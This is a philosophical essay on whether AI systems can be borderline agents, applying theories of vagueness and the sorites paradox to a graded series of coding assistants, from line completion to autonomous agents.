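# Borderline cases of agency in AI systems

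## What "agent", "borderline" and "indeterminate" mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry opens by defining an agent, in the most general sense, as a being with the capacity to act. Few philosophers or computer scientists would object to this definition, mostly because it leaves open what acting requires. An adult human has this capacity and a stone does not. Many AI systems are harder to place because they have some features of a clear agent but lack others, or have them to a middling degree. There may be a fact about whether such a system is an agent that nobody has yet found, or there may be no such fact, and it can be unclear which is the case.

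Suppose a language model (a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece) has access to web search and its user's calendar, and the user asks it to find a time for a haircut. The program reads the calendar, looks up the barber's opening hours, finds that the shop is closed on the day of the first free slot, and enters the haircut in the next one. It retains nothing after the session, but the calendar entry remains. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) counts language models with access to tools as a significant edge case. It requires an agent, at a minimum, to have a measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals through several adaptive steps, and maintain a representation of the environment between interactions. The calendar assistant does fairly well on the first two requirements but fails the third, unless the calendar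 counts as part of the assistant.

Informed people disagree about systems of this kind. In *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, Facal (2026) reports the views of two speakers on a panel at a May 2026 symposium on agency held by IVADO, a Canadian research consortium. Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at Stockholm University, denied that present language models are agents in any meaningful sense. She argued that they have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and reproduce statistical patterns in text. Dominic Martin, who teaches ethics at the Université du Québec à Montréal, said that an agent must be able to represent parts of the world, have some motivational state such as a goal or preference, and be able to act in light of both. He thought the threshold for agency might be lower than people often assume. Facal does not report whether Martin would count anything like the calendar assistant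 as an agent, but it might meet his conditions.

Hattiangadi and Martin could agree on every line of the haircut session's log, so their disagreement must be about something other than what it records. Their requirements are closer than their conclusions, since the representations and motivations Martin requires are similar to the beliefs and desires Hattiangadi requires. They may disagree about the machine, specifically whether the model has internal states of the right kind, or about language, if one of them uses a stricter sense of "representation" than the other. They might also agree on both points and still find that the assistant is a borderline case of agency.

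### What acting might require

Philosophers tend to begin by contrasting what a person does with what happens to them. If a gust of wind knocks a man down and he gets up, the fall happened to him, but getting up is something he did. Ferrero (2022), in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency*, works from examples like this and concedes that some ordinary human cases, such as sneezing or acting under a compulsion, are hard to classify. Quick definitions do not help much. Defining agency as the power to make things happen, for example, would count vinegar as an agent because it curdles milk.

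Most philosophers of action either defend or attack an account that goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson's work in the 1950s and 1960s. On this standard conception, an agent is a being that can act intentionally, and acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason. Someone who turns on a light may alert a burglar without intending to. Alerting the burglar is still something the person does, because the same event is intentional when described as turning on the light. In Davidson's early version, the intention consists of a desire for some end and a belief about how to reach it. The conception is usually paired with a causal theory, which requires the desire and belief to cause the movement in the right way. Davidson's example of the wrong way is a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope, and is so unnerved by the thought that his grip loosens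 and the man falls. The climber has not performed an action. Two systems could therefore behave identically while only one of them acted, so someone who holds this theory may need more than a log of the haircut session to decide whether the system acted.

Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers who model agency on human intentional action find it difficult to give a positive account of more elementary forms. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, start with these simpler forms and set three conditions. The system must distinguish itself from its surroundings, without relying on an observer to draw the boundary. It must be an active source of its interactions with its environment. And it must regulate this activity according to some norm. Very simple cell-like systems can meet all three conditions without having beliefs or desires.

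This minimal conception is broader than the standard one, but it does not automatically include machines. Barandiaran and his co-authors hold that the norm comes from the system's work to keep itself in existence. They do not restrict agency to living things in principle, but present artificial systems do no such work. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) places accounts of this family, which ground agency in biological organisation, at one end of a spectrum, and the views of philosophers such as Luciano Floridi, who recognises non-human forms of agency, at the other.

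Computer scientists have mostly used less demanding definitions. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, so a thermostat qualifies. Barandiaran and colleagues quote this definition as an example of a loose one. Companies that build on language models have their own definitions, and Bent compares two of them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applies the word to systems in which a language model directs its own processes and its use of tools. The software company LangChain applies it to any system that uses a language model to decide the control flow of an application, that is, which step the program takes next. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings had already warned in 1995 that "agent" was in danger of becoming a "noise term".

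Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, suggested at the IVADO symposium that the trouble starts with treating agency as one all-or-nothing concept. He distinguished three levels:

- Minimal agency is the adaptive pursuit of goals in interaction with an environment.
- Intentional agency is the same with beliefs, desires and intentions.
- Rational agency is the same again with reflection on one's reasons, and the ability to revise one's beliefs and desires in their light. Sebo associates it mainly with adult humans.

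According to Facal, Sebo's minimal agency does not require a system to maintain its own existence, so a machine can qualify for it more easily than it can meet Barandiaran's conditions. The calendar assistant has a reasonable claim to minimal agency. Whether it also has intentional agency is roughly the point on which Hattiangadi and Martin disagree. Sebo would replace the question of whether AI systems are "really" agents with questions about the capacities relevant to the issue at hand, such as moral status or responsibility. This removes much of the confusion, but each level of agency can still have hard cases. A program that retries a failed web search once adapts a little, but someone still has to decide whether that counts as adaptive pursuit of a goal.

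### Borderline cases and indeterminacy

A word is vague when it has borderline cases and no evident sharp boundary. A borderline case is one to which the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even for someone who knows the relevant facts. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, introduces vague words by contrasting whether Mary has eleven siblings, which can be settled by counting, with whether she has many, which can remain unclear after the count. The most familiar vague word is "tall". A man of 150 cm is not tall and a man of 210 cm is, but people hesitate over a man of 180 cm, and a more accurate tape measure would not help them. "Heap" is vague in the same way. Ten thousand grains make a heap and one grain does not, yet no single grain seems to mark the change.

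Égré illustrates the point with a simple model. Suppose that the height a man must exceed to count as tall varies from one occasion to another, following a bell curve centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. A man of 180 cm then has a 50% chance of exceeding that height, a man of 185 cm about 84%, and a man of 190 cm about 98%. The probability rises smoothly with height. The model describes how people's use of the word varies, but does not by itself settle whether a man of 183 cm is tall. The use of nouns can vary in this way too. People disagree with each other about whether an elevator is a vehicle, and are inconsistent in their own answers.

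People may also hesitate over a case because they haven't yet used a method that would settle it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry describes a mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese. She calculates his body mass index and, if that leaves the matter open, consults a chart of weight for height. If some further method would settle the question, the boy is a borderline case only relative to the methods she has tried. If no possible inquiry would settle it, he is what the entry calls an absolute borderline case, the only kind that is borderline in the strict sense. The doubt then probably comes from the concept of obesity rather than from the measurements.

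Epistemic uncertainty means not knowing a fact that exists, ordinarily one that more evidence could reveal. Indeterminacy means that no fact settles whether a statement is true. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness, when it's neither determinately true nor determinately false*, describes borderline cases in terms of indeterminacy, as those in which a property is neither determinately present nor determinately absent. Epistemicists, including the philosopher Timothy Williamson, instead hold that "tall" has an exact boundary that nobody can locate. On their view, borderline cases involve ignorance that measuring someone's height can't remove. "Borderline" and "indeterminate" should therefore not be treated as synonyms. A borderline case is one that stays unclear even after the facts have been gathered, and indeterminacy is one explanation of why.

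### Five sources of doubt

A person who hesitates over the calendar assistant may do so for any of five reasons.

A case may be unclear because evidence is missing. A parent in the hallway, for example, cannot tell whether the child in bed is asleep or only pretending. With the assistant, we might not know whether the model keeps anything like a stable goal while it works through the steps. Finding out would require running tests or examining the model's internal workings.

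The word may also have several meanings. "Child", for example, can mean a son or daughter of any age or a young person, so a woman of forty is a child only in the first sense. A speaker can resolve this kind of doubt by saying which meaning she intends. Suppose the assistant is an agent in LangChain's sense but not in Davidson's. One person can then call it an agent while another denies it, and both can be right if they are using the word in these different senses.

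Or the answer may depend on a frame, meaning the choices of boundary, variables, goals and relevant changes that someone makes before asking whether a system is an agent. Speed depends on a frame in a similar way. A passenger walking through a fast train moves at walking pace relative to the train and at well over a hundred kilometres an hour relative to the ground. The assistant carries something over from one session to the next only if its boundary includes the calendar as well as the model.

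In other cases it is unclear which individual the question is about. A gardener who finds a dozen stems rising from one root may not know whether to count one shrub or twelve. Barandiaran and colleagues give the example of a table, pen, paper, computer and lamp, which make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. This doubt also arises with AI systems, since one model can run in many sessions at once and several models can share a task. The problem is closely related to frame-dependence, because drawing a boundary is one of the choices that make up a frame. But a person can be sure that something is acting without knowing whether it is one thing or many.

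Finally, the word may be vague. A man with thinning hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, because neither the concept of baldness nor the way people use the word "bald" sets an exact number of hairs as the cutoff (Varzi 2003, *Vagueness*).

Philosophers disagree about whether vagueness is a kind of ambiguity. Égré classes it as one in which the possible precise meanings are close together. "Tall", for example, could mean "taller than 185 cm" or "taller than 186 cm", whereas the two meanings of "bat" are unrelated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on vagueness keeps the two apart because a speaker can choose between the meanings of an ambiguous word but cannot make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. The encyclopedia's distinction is more useful for classifying AI systems, because we can use it to predict whether asking "what do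 you mean by agent?" will end the argument.

Even so, "agent" is more complicated than "tall", because height is a single quantity. Égré notes that words such as "intelligent" leave open which qualities matter and how to combine them, and "agent" appears to be like this. In Bent's ratings, a robot vacuum cleaner reaches an intermediate level for autonomy and for keeping track of its situation over time, but only the lowest level for the complexity of its goals, and it does worst of all on learning. Someone who cares mainly about independent operation will be more impressed by it than someone who cares about learning. Their doubt is partly like doubt between two meanings of a word and partly like doubt about where on a scale to put the cut-off, though they are not using different dictionary senses of "agent".

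To separate vagueness from other sources of doubt, it helps to ask whether the doubt would remain if one knew every relevant fact and had fixed the meaning and the frame. Two restrictions keep this question from being trivial. The relevant facts are about how the system works and what it does, and do not include the answer itself. The meaning must also be chosen from conceptions that people already use. Stipulating an exact cut-off would always end the doubt, but only by changing the subject. The encyclopedia entry on vagueness illustrates this with a two-headed man who loses one head. One could conclude that he has been decapitated by declaring that "decapitate" means "remove a head", but this would not settle whether he has been decapitated in the original sense.

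The first two sources probably explain most of the disagreement between Hattiangadi and Martin. To resolve it, they would need to know more about what happens inside the model and agree on how much a belief or a representation requires. Facal's account of the panel doesn't imply that any doubt would remain after that, but it doesn't rule this out.

### Degrees without borderline cases

Even if agency comes in degrees, it does not follow that some systems are neither determinately agents nor determinately non-agents. Martin and two other speakers at the symposium described agency as a matter of degree, and *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper from the University of Michigan, likewise treats AI systems as capable of exercising some degree of it.

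A property can come in degrees without having borderline cases. Schwitzgebel (2006), in *Can a State Be Half-Conscious*, gives the example of having money. Some people have more money than others, but one cent is already money, so (leaving aside debts and the like) a person either has some or has none. Being red also comes in degrees, but it does have borderline cases, such as the shades between red and orange. We therefore have to examine each property that comes in degrees to find out whether it has borderline cases.

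Schwitzgebel was writing about consciousness, which he then thought was more like having money. By 2023 he had decided that it was more like being green. His main reason was that most scientific theories base consciousness on something graded, such as how widely the brain shares a piece of information, and give no reason to pick one exact amount as enough. One can make a similar argument about agency, to the extent that planning, memory and adaptation are also graded. The argument gives some support to the idea of borderline agents but doesn't prove it, because a gradual change can produce an abrupt one, as when steadily cooling water freezes at zero degrees. Schwitzgebel denies that consciousness works this way. Whether a similarly abrupt change happens as a system gains memory and tools depends on how such systems work, and observing that agency has degrees doesn't settle it.

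Some recent definitions of "agent" deliberately set a minimum for being an agent and then measure degrees of agency above it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) requires five elements as "a floor, not a score", and uses further elements to determine the degree. Bent sets three minimum requirements and rates the systems that meet them on five dimensions. If the minimum is sharp, a system can barely meet it and still definitely be an agent. But the minimum is only as sharp as the words that describe it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* accepts the five elements even as "partial structures". Few real systems would qualify otherwise, but this raises the question of how partial the elements can be. Bent requires an agent's actions to alter its environment "meaningfully", and people could disagree about whether adding a haircut appointment to a calendar does that.

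## From code completion to an autonomous coding agent

Coding assistants are useful for studying borderline agency because their makers have added abilities to them gradually. They range from programs that finish the line a programmer is typing, which few people would call agents, to systems that decide for themselves what software to build, which most people would. Each system in the table below has the abilities of those above it and one more. A test is a small program that checks whether other code does what it should, and a ticket is an entry in a team's list of bugs to fix and features to build.

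| Step | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Completes a line of code |
| 1 | Writes a whole function |
| 2 | Edits a file on request |
| 3 | Runs the tests and reports the results |
| 4 | Changes the code and reruns the tests until they pass |
| 5 | Chooses which files to change and which tools to use |
| 6 | Works for hours without asking for approval |
| 7 | Picks its own tickets |
| 8 | Sets its own projects |

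Existing products cover much of this series. GitHub (2025) described its assistant, Copilot, as ranging from code completion through chat and multi-file edits to agents. In February 2025, it previewed two features that are far apart in the table (GitHub 2025). Next edit suggestions use a programmer's recent changes to guess the next one, which is close to step 0. Agent mode finds and fixes errors in its own code and infers unstated tasks that the request requires. According to Visual Studio Code's *Introducing Copilot agent mode* (2025), it works out which files are relevant, proposes edits and commands, checks the results and repeats the cycle. However, the user has to approve the terminal commands and, according to GitHub's *Agent mode 101*, also chooses which tools are available. Agent mode in this form reaches step 4 and most of step 5, but not step 6.

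OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, goes further. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that in May 2026 more than 70% of users gave Codex a task that would take a person over an hour. This is indirect evidence for step 6, since it measures how long a person would need and not how long Codex ran alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the success rate of agents working unaided inside the company rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

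A success rate does not measure agency. A human contractor who finished 46% of her jobs would be unreliable but no less of an agent. The breakdown by type of work is more useful because it shows that the same system can belong at step 6 for one job and need a good deal of help with another. OpenAI's agents succeeded alone 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves finished models to users.

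Examples of steps 7 and 8 are harder to find. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), which covers an earlier OpenAI report, reports that people still set the priorities and agents rarely do high-level planning. By November the division of labour had become less clear. Infobae reports that one OpenAI researcher told the company that the main idea behind a piece of work on GPT-6.2 Astra was their own, but that it only began to work well after Codex suggested a modification. A Princeton-led team went further and gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the agents proposed directions that impressed expert reviewers, but dropped their most ambitious targets within a day and produced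 papers that the original authors rejected. The agents chose their own directions within a question set by somebody else, so they fall somewhere between step 6 and step 8. Their poor judgment doesn't place them lower, because people can also set themselves bad projects.

### The sorites argument

Philosophers usually credit the sorites paradox to Eubulides, a Greek of the fourth century BC, and its name comes from the Greek word for a heap. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) sets out several versions. The simplest has one premise about the start of a series and one for each move along it. On the coding series it runs as follows:

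1. The system at step 0 is not an agent.
2. If the system at step 0 is not an agent, neither is the system at step 1.
3. If the system at step 1 is not an agent, neither is the system at step 2.
4. If the system at step 2 is not an agent, neither is the system at step 3.
5. If the system at step 3 is not an agent, neither is the system at step 4.
6. If the system at step 4 is not an agent, neither is the system at step 5.
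7. If the system at step 5 is not an agent, neither is the system at step 6.
8. If the system at step 6 is not an agent, neither is the system at step 7.
9. If the system at step 7 is not an agent, neither is the system at step 8.

It follows that a system that sets its own projects is not an agent. The argument uses only one rule of inference, that "if A then B" and A together imply B, and applies it eight times. It also works in reverse: if we assume that the system at step 8 is an agent and take away one ability at a time, we conclude that a program that completes a line of code is an agent too.

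The argument is not yet very persuasive, because someone can simply deny premise 5 or 7. The encyclopedia lists three conditions for a proper sorites series. The word must apply at one end and not at the other, the items must be ordered along a dimension that decides whether it applies, and neighbours must differ only slightly. Nine coding systems are too few to meet the last condition, but more are easy to add. Between steps 5 and 6, we could add one system that stops for approval after every minute of work, another that stops after every two minutes, and so on up to 480 minutes, or eight hours. Premise 7 is then replaced by several hundred premises of the form "if a system that stops after *n* minutes is not an agent, neither is one that stops after *n* + 1", and it is hard to find one to deny. Between steps 7 and 8, the tickets could become gradually broader, from "correct the spelling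 on this button" to "make the product better".

If code completion is not an agent and an autonomous coding agent is, then by ordinary logic some system in the series between them is not an agent while the next one is. Yet it seems absurd to say which system that is.

### Nothing, everything, a sharp boundary or vagueness

Schwitzgebel argues for borderline consciousness by elimination. Either nothing is conscious, everything is, there is a sharp boundary between the conscious and the nonconscious, or consciousness is vague. He thinks that people who take a broadly naturalistic view of the mind should conclude that it is vague. He does not apply the argument to agency. The discussion below tries to do so, although agency differs from consciousness in some respects.

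On one view, none of the nine systems is an agent. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) holds that AI systems have no agency, "at least not in a meaningful sense", because people set their purposes from outside and any randomness in their behaviour is there by design. Until artificial general intelligence exists, the paper argues, what AI systems produce is due primarily to design decisions. But "primarily" is a matter of degree. Designers' choices explain a great deal of what a line completer produces, and presumably somewhat less of what a system produces after picking its own tickets for a month.

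Schwitzgebel suggests that people who deny that anything is conscious could give up the word and ask instead about whatever natural property is present in the cases that most philosophers call conscious and absent in the others. That property will still have either a sharp boundary or a vague one. The same reply works for someone who refuses to call software an agent. They still need a word for what a system that runs unattended for six hours has and a line completer lacks, if only to decide which of them to watch, and that word will have the same borderline cases as "agent".

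The opposite view is that all nine systems are agents. Russell and Norvig's definition, which already covers thermostats, also covers a line completer, since the completer takes in keystrokes and puts text on a screen. Premise 1 is then false. This view is easier to accept than the parallel view about consciousness, because most people balk at calling an electron conscious, while an engineer can call a thermostat an agent without difficulty. But the definition only moves the problem to simpler systems. One could extend the series below step 0 to an editor that inserts a closing bracket after every opening one, then to a keyboard that only sends letters, and ask where perceiving and acting begin.

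The remaining options are a sharp boundary and vagueness. A sharp boundary could mark a large and sudden change, or the arrival of a very small amount of agency. Schwitzgebel challenges the idea of a large change with a dilemma about consciousness. When water freezes, many of its properties change together, so that one can cut a block out of it or rest a coin on it. If consciousness began that abruptly, much else should change at the same moment, but he finds no such coordinated change across the animal kingdom, and not in every passage from sleep to waking. If nothing else changes, it is hard to say why the boundary matters.

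He objects to the idea of a very small amount of consciousness by asking what creature could have it. A lizard sees rather well, so if it is conscious at all, its experience is presumably more than a single grey dot. The search for a minimal case ends with something about as simple as a thermostat, which is close to saying that everything is conscious. This objection is much weaker for agency, because people who accept Russell and Norvig's definition already expect the smallest agents to be about that simple. It is still strong against anyone who thinks agency begins in the middle of the coding series in a very small amount, since a program that can write a function is already quite complicated.

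### Is the feedback loop a real break?

If the coding series has a sharp boundary, it is most plausibly between steps 3 and 4. At step 3, a person sees the test results and decides what to do about them, whereas at step 4 the program uses them to change the code and try again. This feedback loop is arguably either closed or open, like an electrical circuit. Microsoft's *Get started with GitHub Copilot agent mode* draws a similar distinction between ask mode, which stops after one response, and agent mode, which continues until it reaches the goal in the prompt or needs more input. Agent mode also introduced the abilities to repair errors, choose files and run commands all at once, which looks somewhat like the coordinated change that Schwitzgebel fails to find for consciousness.

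However, the abilities arrived together because GitHub released them together, and a system can have some of them without the others. GitHub now puts ask, plan and agent modes in a single menu. Plan mode writes a detailed implementation plan, which is more planning than the system at step 4 needs to do, but agent mode carries out the plan.

Some systems lie between steps 3 and 4. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) describes three, built to test whether the elaborate coding agents of the time did better than very simple methods on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The simplest, "retry", runs a language model on the problem and then runs the example tests on its code. If the code fails, it runs the model again, up to five times in all. The model gets no information about the failure, so any improvement comes from variation in its answers to the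 same question. "Warming" does the same but makes the model's output slightly more random at each attempt. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and moves to more expensive ones after a failure. The elaborate agents instead tried to debug the failed code, explored alternative solutions, or had the model write a reflection on its mistake before the next attempt.

In all of these the test result affects what happens next, so the loop is closed in the sense used in the comparison with a circuit. But retrying without any information about the failure is a very limited kind of adaptation, much like repeatedly pressing the button of a broken lift. This kind of system can be changed in small steps into one that uses the error message to rewrite the faulty line, for instance by giving the model one word of the message, then two. Schwitzgebel makes a similar point about ice, since freezing also has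 intermediate stages when viewed closely enough.

On HumanEval, Kapoor and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between warming and the best of the elaborate agents, although in one case the costs differed by a factor of more than fifty. The problems were short and the models dated from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers acknowledge that debugging and reflection may matter more on harder tasks. Still, on problems like these, an observer who saw only the finished code could not have told whether the system had responded to its mistakes or had just generated another attempt.

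How much a person controls the program also varies. Suppose a programmer must approve each command before it runs. She helps steer the program if she reads every command and rejects some, but if she approves them without looking, the program is effectively running on its own. Most users are probably somewhere in between, reading commands that contain "delete" and approving the rest unread.

A closed loop is nevertheless a better place to draw the line than 47 minutes between approvals, because it changes the explanation of the system's behaviour: the program, rather than a person, now corrects the errors. This line suits Sebo's minimal agency, the adaptive pursuit of goals. It is much less useful for intentional agency, because someone who requires beliefs and intentions will want to know what happens inside the model, however it receives the test results. Even for minimal agency the boundary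 is imprecise, and blind retrying is a borderline case.

### Three theories of the unclear region

Even if "agent" is vague, it may be true or false that the system at step 5 is an agent. Whether there is a fact we don't know or no fact at all depends on the theory of vagueness. Schwitzgebel's argument could succeed for agency without settling this, because he offers a version for epistemicists. They can ask whether "conscious" is more like "green" or more like being in the lowest orbital of a hydrogen atom, and if it is more like "green", treat it the same way. From here on, "agent" means a minimal agent, so the only question is how much adaptive pursuit of a goal is enough.

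**Epistemicism** treats vagueness as ignorance of a sharp boundary somewhere in the series. Suppose the boundary falls between the system that stops for approval after 46 minutes and the one that stops after 47. Then the premise linking those two systems is false, and the sorites argument fails without any change to ordinary logic. Williamson explains our ignorance by what he calls a margin for error. Someone who calls the 47-minute system an agent would be right, but only by luck, because she would have said the same about the 46-minute system and been wrong. She therefore doesn't know that the 47-minute system is an agent. Reading the source code would not help her, since she already knows how both systems work. Williamson thinks the boundary depends on how all the speakers of the language are disposed to use the word "agent", in a way too complicated for anyone to work out, so no test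 could find it.

The most common objection to epistemicism is that it is hard to see what could put the boundary at 47 minutes rather than 48. The difficulty is especially plain with "agent", because programmers have applied the word to coding systems for only a few years and companies define it in conflicting ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on vagueness, Williamson's answer is that much meaning comes about by default, and that a statement is false if nothing makes it true. By that rule, a disputed system would not be an agent. But if nothing makes it true that the system is a mere tool, that statement is false too, and the rule gives no reason to prefer one description over the other.

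An example in MacFarlane's *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe* gives another reason to doubt that the hesitation is a kind of ignorance. One coin is borderline shiny and another is borderline old, and a person half-believes that the first is shiny and half-believes that the second is old. If she were simply uncertain about two unrelated facts, like the results of two coin tosses, she should believe that both are true only to degree 0.25. MacFarlane finds nothing irrational in half-believing that both are true. It seems equally reasonable to half-believe that a coding system is an agent and has a long manual, when both descriptions are borderline. The idea comes from Stephen Schiffer, but MacFarlane shows that Schiffer's rules for such beliefs contradict each other in some cases. The intuition therefore still lacks a satisfactory theory, though it suggests that being pulled both ways differs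 from not knowing.

**Supervaluationism** replaces the hidden boundary with a range of permissible ones. A sharpening makes a vague word exact without contradicting its clear uses. A statement is true if true on every sharpening, false if false on every sharpening, and otherwise neither. Suppose "agent" has three sharpenings. Agency might start at step 4, where the system responds to the results of its actions, at step 5, where it also chooses its means, or at step 6, where it keeps going without a person to steer it. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) gives some support to this kind of arrangement because it divides agency into levels and notes that researchers may differ over which level qualifies.

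| System | Agency starts at 4 | Agency starts at 5 | Agency starts at 6 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3 | no | no | no | not an agent |
| Step 4 | yes | no | no | indeterminate |
| Step 5 | yes | yes | no | indeterminate |
| Step 6 | yes | yes | yes | agent |

Steps 0 to 2 are classified the same way as step 3, and steps 7 and 8 the same way as step 6. "If the system at step 4 is an agent, so is the system at step 5" is true on all three sharpenings, although both of its parts are indeterminate. The theory is therefore consistent with the obvious fact that step 5 has the better claim to agency. In the sorites argument, premises 5, 6 and 7 are each false on one sharpening and true on the other two, so each is neither true nor false. The general claim that no move along the series makes the difference is false, because it is false on every sharpening.

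But this makes it true that agency starts at some step, though not true of step 4, step 5 or step 6 that it starts there. Critics find this close to cheating, because supervaluationists seem to affirm a sharp boundary and then take it back. Supervaluationists reply that the word "agent" would be precise only if it were true of a particular step that agency starts there. Rosanna Keefe, who defends the theory, grants that the result is counterintuitive but accepts it because she thinks the theory does better overall than its rivals.

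**Degree theory** replaces the assumption that a statement is simply true or not with truth values from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). Suppose "the system at step 3 is an agent" has the value 0, and the corresponding statements for steps 4, 5 and 6 have the values 0.4, 0.5 and 1. On a common set of rules due to the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, the value of "not A" is 1 minus the value of A, and the value of "if A then B" is 1 minus any drop in value from A to B. Premise 5 takes us from "the system at step 3 is not an agent", with value 1, to "the system at step 4 is not an agent", with value 0.6, so the premise has the value 0.6. Premise 6 has the value 0.9 and premise 7 the value 0.5. Together the three premises fall short of complete truth by 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1, which equals the total drop in value from the argument's true starting premise to its false conclusion. With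 500 evenly spaced systems in place of these three moves, every premise would have the value 0.998. This is an attractive explanation of why each premise seems acceptable even though accepting all of them leads to a false conclusion.

The theory gives the wrong results for combined statements. Its value for "A and B" is the lower of the two values, so "the system at step 4 is an agent and the system at step 5 is not" and "the systems at steps 4 and 5 are both agents" both have the value 0.4. But the first ought to be plainly false, as it is for the supervaluationist, because the system at step 5 can do everything the system at step 4 can and more. MacFarlane adapts this objection from Keefe, who used the example of a taller and a shorter man, and he calls the result highly counterintuitive. He also defends degrees of truth against other criticisms. He points out that if a statement is half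 true, calling it true is exactly as correct as calling it false, which would explain why we feel pulled both ways. Another problem is that nobody has a method for finding out whether the value at step 4 is 0.4 or 0.41.

### Borderline cases of being borderline

The supervaluationist's table draws a sharp boundary between clear non-agents, which end at step 3, and borderline cases, which begin at step 4. Nothing in the use of the word "agent" seems to justify that boundary. Kapoor and colleagues' blind retrying, which sends five identical requests to a language model, falls between these two steps. Some people will call it a clear non-agent and others borderline, and learning more about the requests will not help them decide. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is twilight, which is borderline between day and night, but it is just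 as unclear when twilight begins.

Supervaluationism has a problem because the phrase "admissible sharpening" is itself vague. If it is unclear whether agency could start at step 3, it is also unclear whether the system at step 3 is indeterminate or definitely not an agent. Collins, in *On the Borders of Vagueness and the Vagueness of Borders*, rejects supervaluationism for this kind of reason and is more hopeful about fuzzy logic, a form of degree theory. But degree theory also needs a point where the value first rises above 0, and it draws a further sharp line at every value between 0 and 1. Mark Sainsbury commented that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". One reply is to treat the numbers as a model, just as a many-sided polygon is a good model of a circle although the circle has no sides. Epistemicists have less to explain, since they can say that we do not know where our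 own ignorance begins.

Some philosophers, including Crispin Wright, think higher-order vagueness is an illusion. They observe that ordinary speakers never mention borderline cases of borderline cases. Defenders reply that people avoid repeating "borderline" because the result is confusing, but that a confusing phrase can still be meaningful. Bobzien (2013), in *Higher-Order Vagueness and Borderline Nestings*, argues that the recent charges of incoherence depend on confusing higher-order vagueness with another kind of borderline borderline case, and fail once the two are distinguished.

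Whoever is right, adding a "borderline" box to a form with boxes for "agent" and "not an agent" reduces the damage from a mistake, because confusing neighbouring boxes matters less than confusing "agent" with "not an agent". Some systems will still be hard to classify, even with the extra box.

### Several dimensions and no agreed weights

The series treats agency as a single scale, although Bent's mixed ratings for the robot vacuum cleaner suggest that it is not one. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed existing definitions and found three groups of features that lead people to call an AI system more agentic. The first concerns the environment and goals, including how complex they are and how long the task takes. The second concerns supervision, and the third concerns the system's design, including whether it uses tools and whether the model controls what happens next. Kapoor and colleagues treat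 agency as a spectrum but do not say how to weight the three groups.

Consider two coding systems. The night updater runs for six hours without supervision, replacing old software components with new ones and repeating a fixed procedure until the tests pass. The careful assistant chooses its own files and tools, but waits for approval before every command. Neither has a place in the table at the start of this section, since the updater reaches step 6 without having passed step 5. Suppose everybody agrees on scores from 0 to 1. The updater gets 0.9 for independence and 0.2 for choice of means, and the assistant gets 0.3 and 0.8. Suppose everybody also agrees that a system is an agent if its weighted average is at least 0.6. If independence has the weight *w* and choice of means the weight 1 − *w*, the averages are:

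- for the updater, 0.9*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*) = 0.2 + 0.7*w*
- for the assistant, 0.3*w* + 0.8(1 − *w*) = 0.8 − 0.5*w*

The assistant is an agent if *w* is 0.4 or less, and the updater is one if *w* is about 0.57 or more. Between those values, neither is. The scores are certain and the cut-off is precise, but the answer still depends on a weight that nobody has fixed. Both systems are borderline as long as a range of weights is permissible. If the cut-off is also vague, there will be more borderline cases. Degree theory has particular trouble with cases like these because its truth values form a single order. The encyclopedia's entry on the sorites paradox makes this point with two reddish patches that differ in hue and brightness, where neither may be redder than the other.

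Disagreement about weights may not be vagueness. David Papineau describes a different kind of indeterminacy with a partly invented story about an Inuit word for whale oil. When traders introduced a petroleum product that looked and worked the same, there was perhaps no answer to whether the word covered it, because nothing had ever decided between "oil from whales" and "oil of this appearance and use". Schwitzgebel calls this kind indeterminacy and contrasts it with in-betweenness, which, as he uses the term, includes doubt about how to combine several features and about how much of one feature is enough. The updater and the assistant are in-between cases if "agent" stands for one thing with several ingredients. They are closer to the whale oil case if some speakers use the word to mean "what works alone" and others "what chooses its means". That second possibility seems more of a risk for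 "agent" than for "conscious", because Schwitzgebel can point to a pain or a visual image and say that consciousness is the obvious thing they have in common. It is less clear what one would point to for agency.

### Conceiving of a borderline agent

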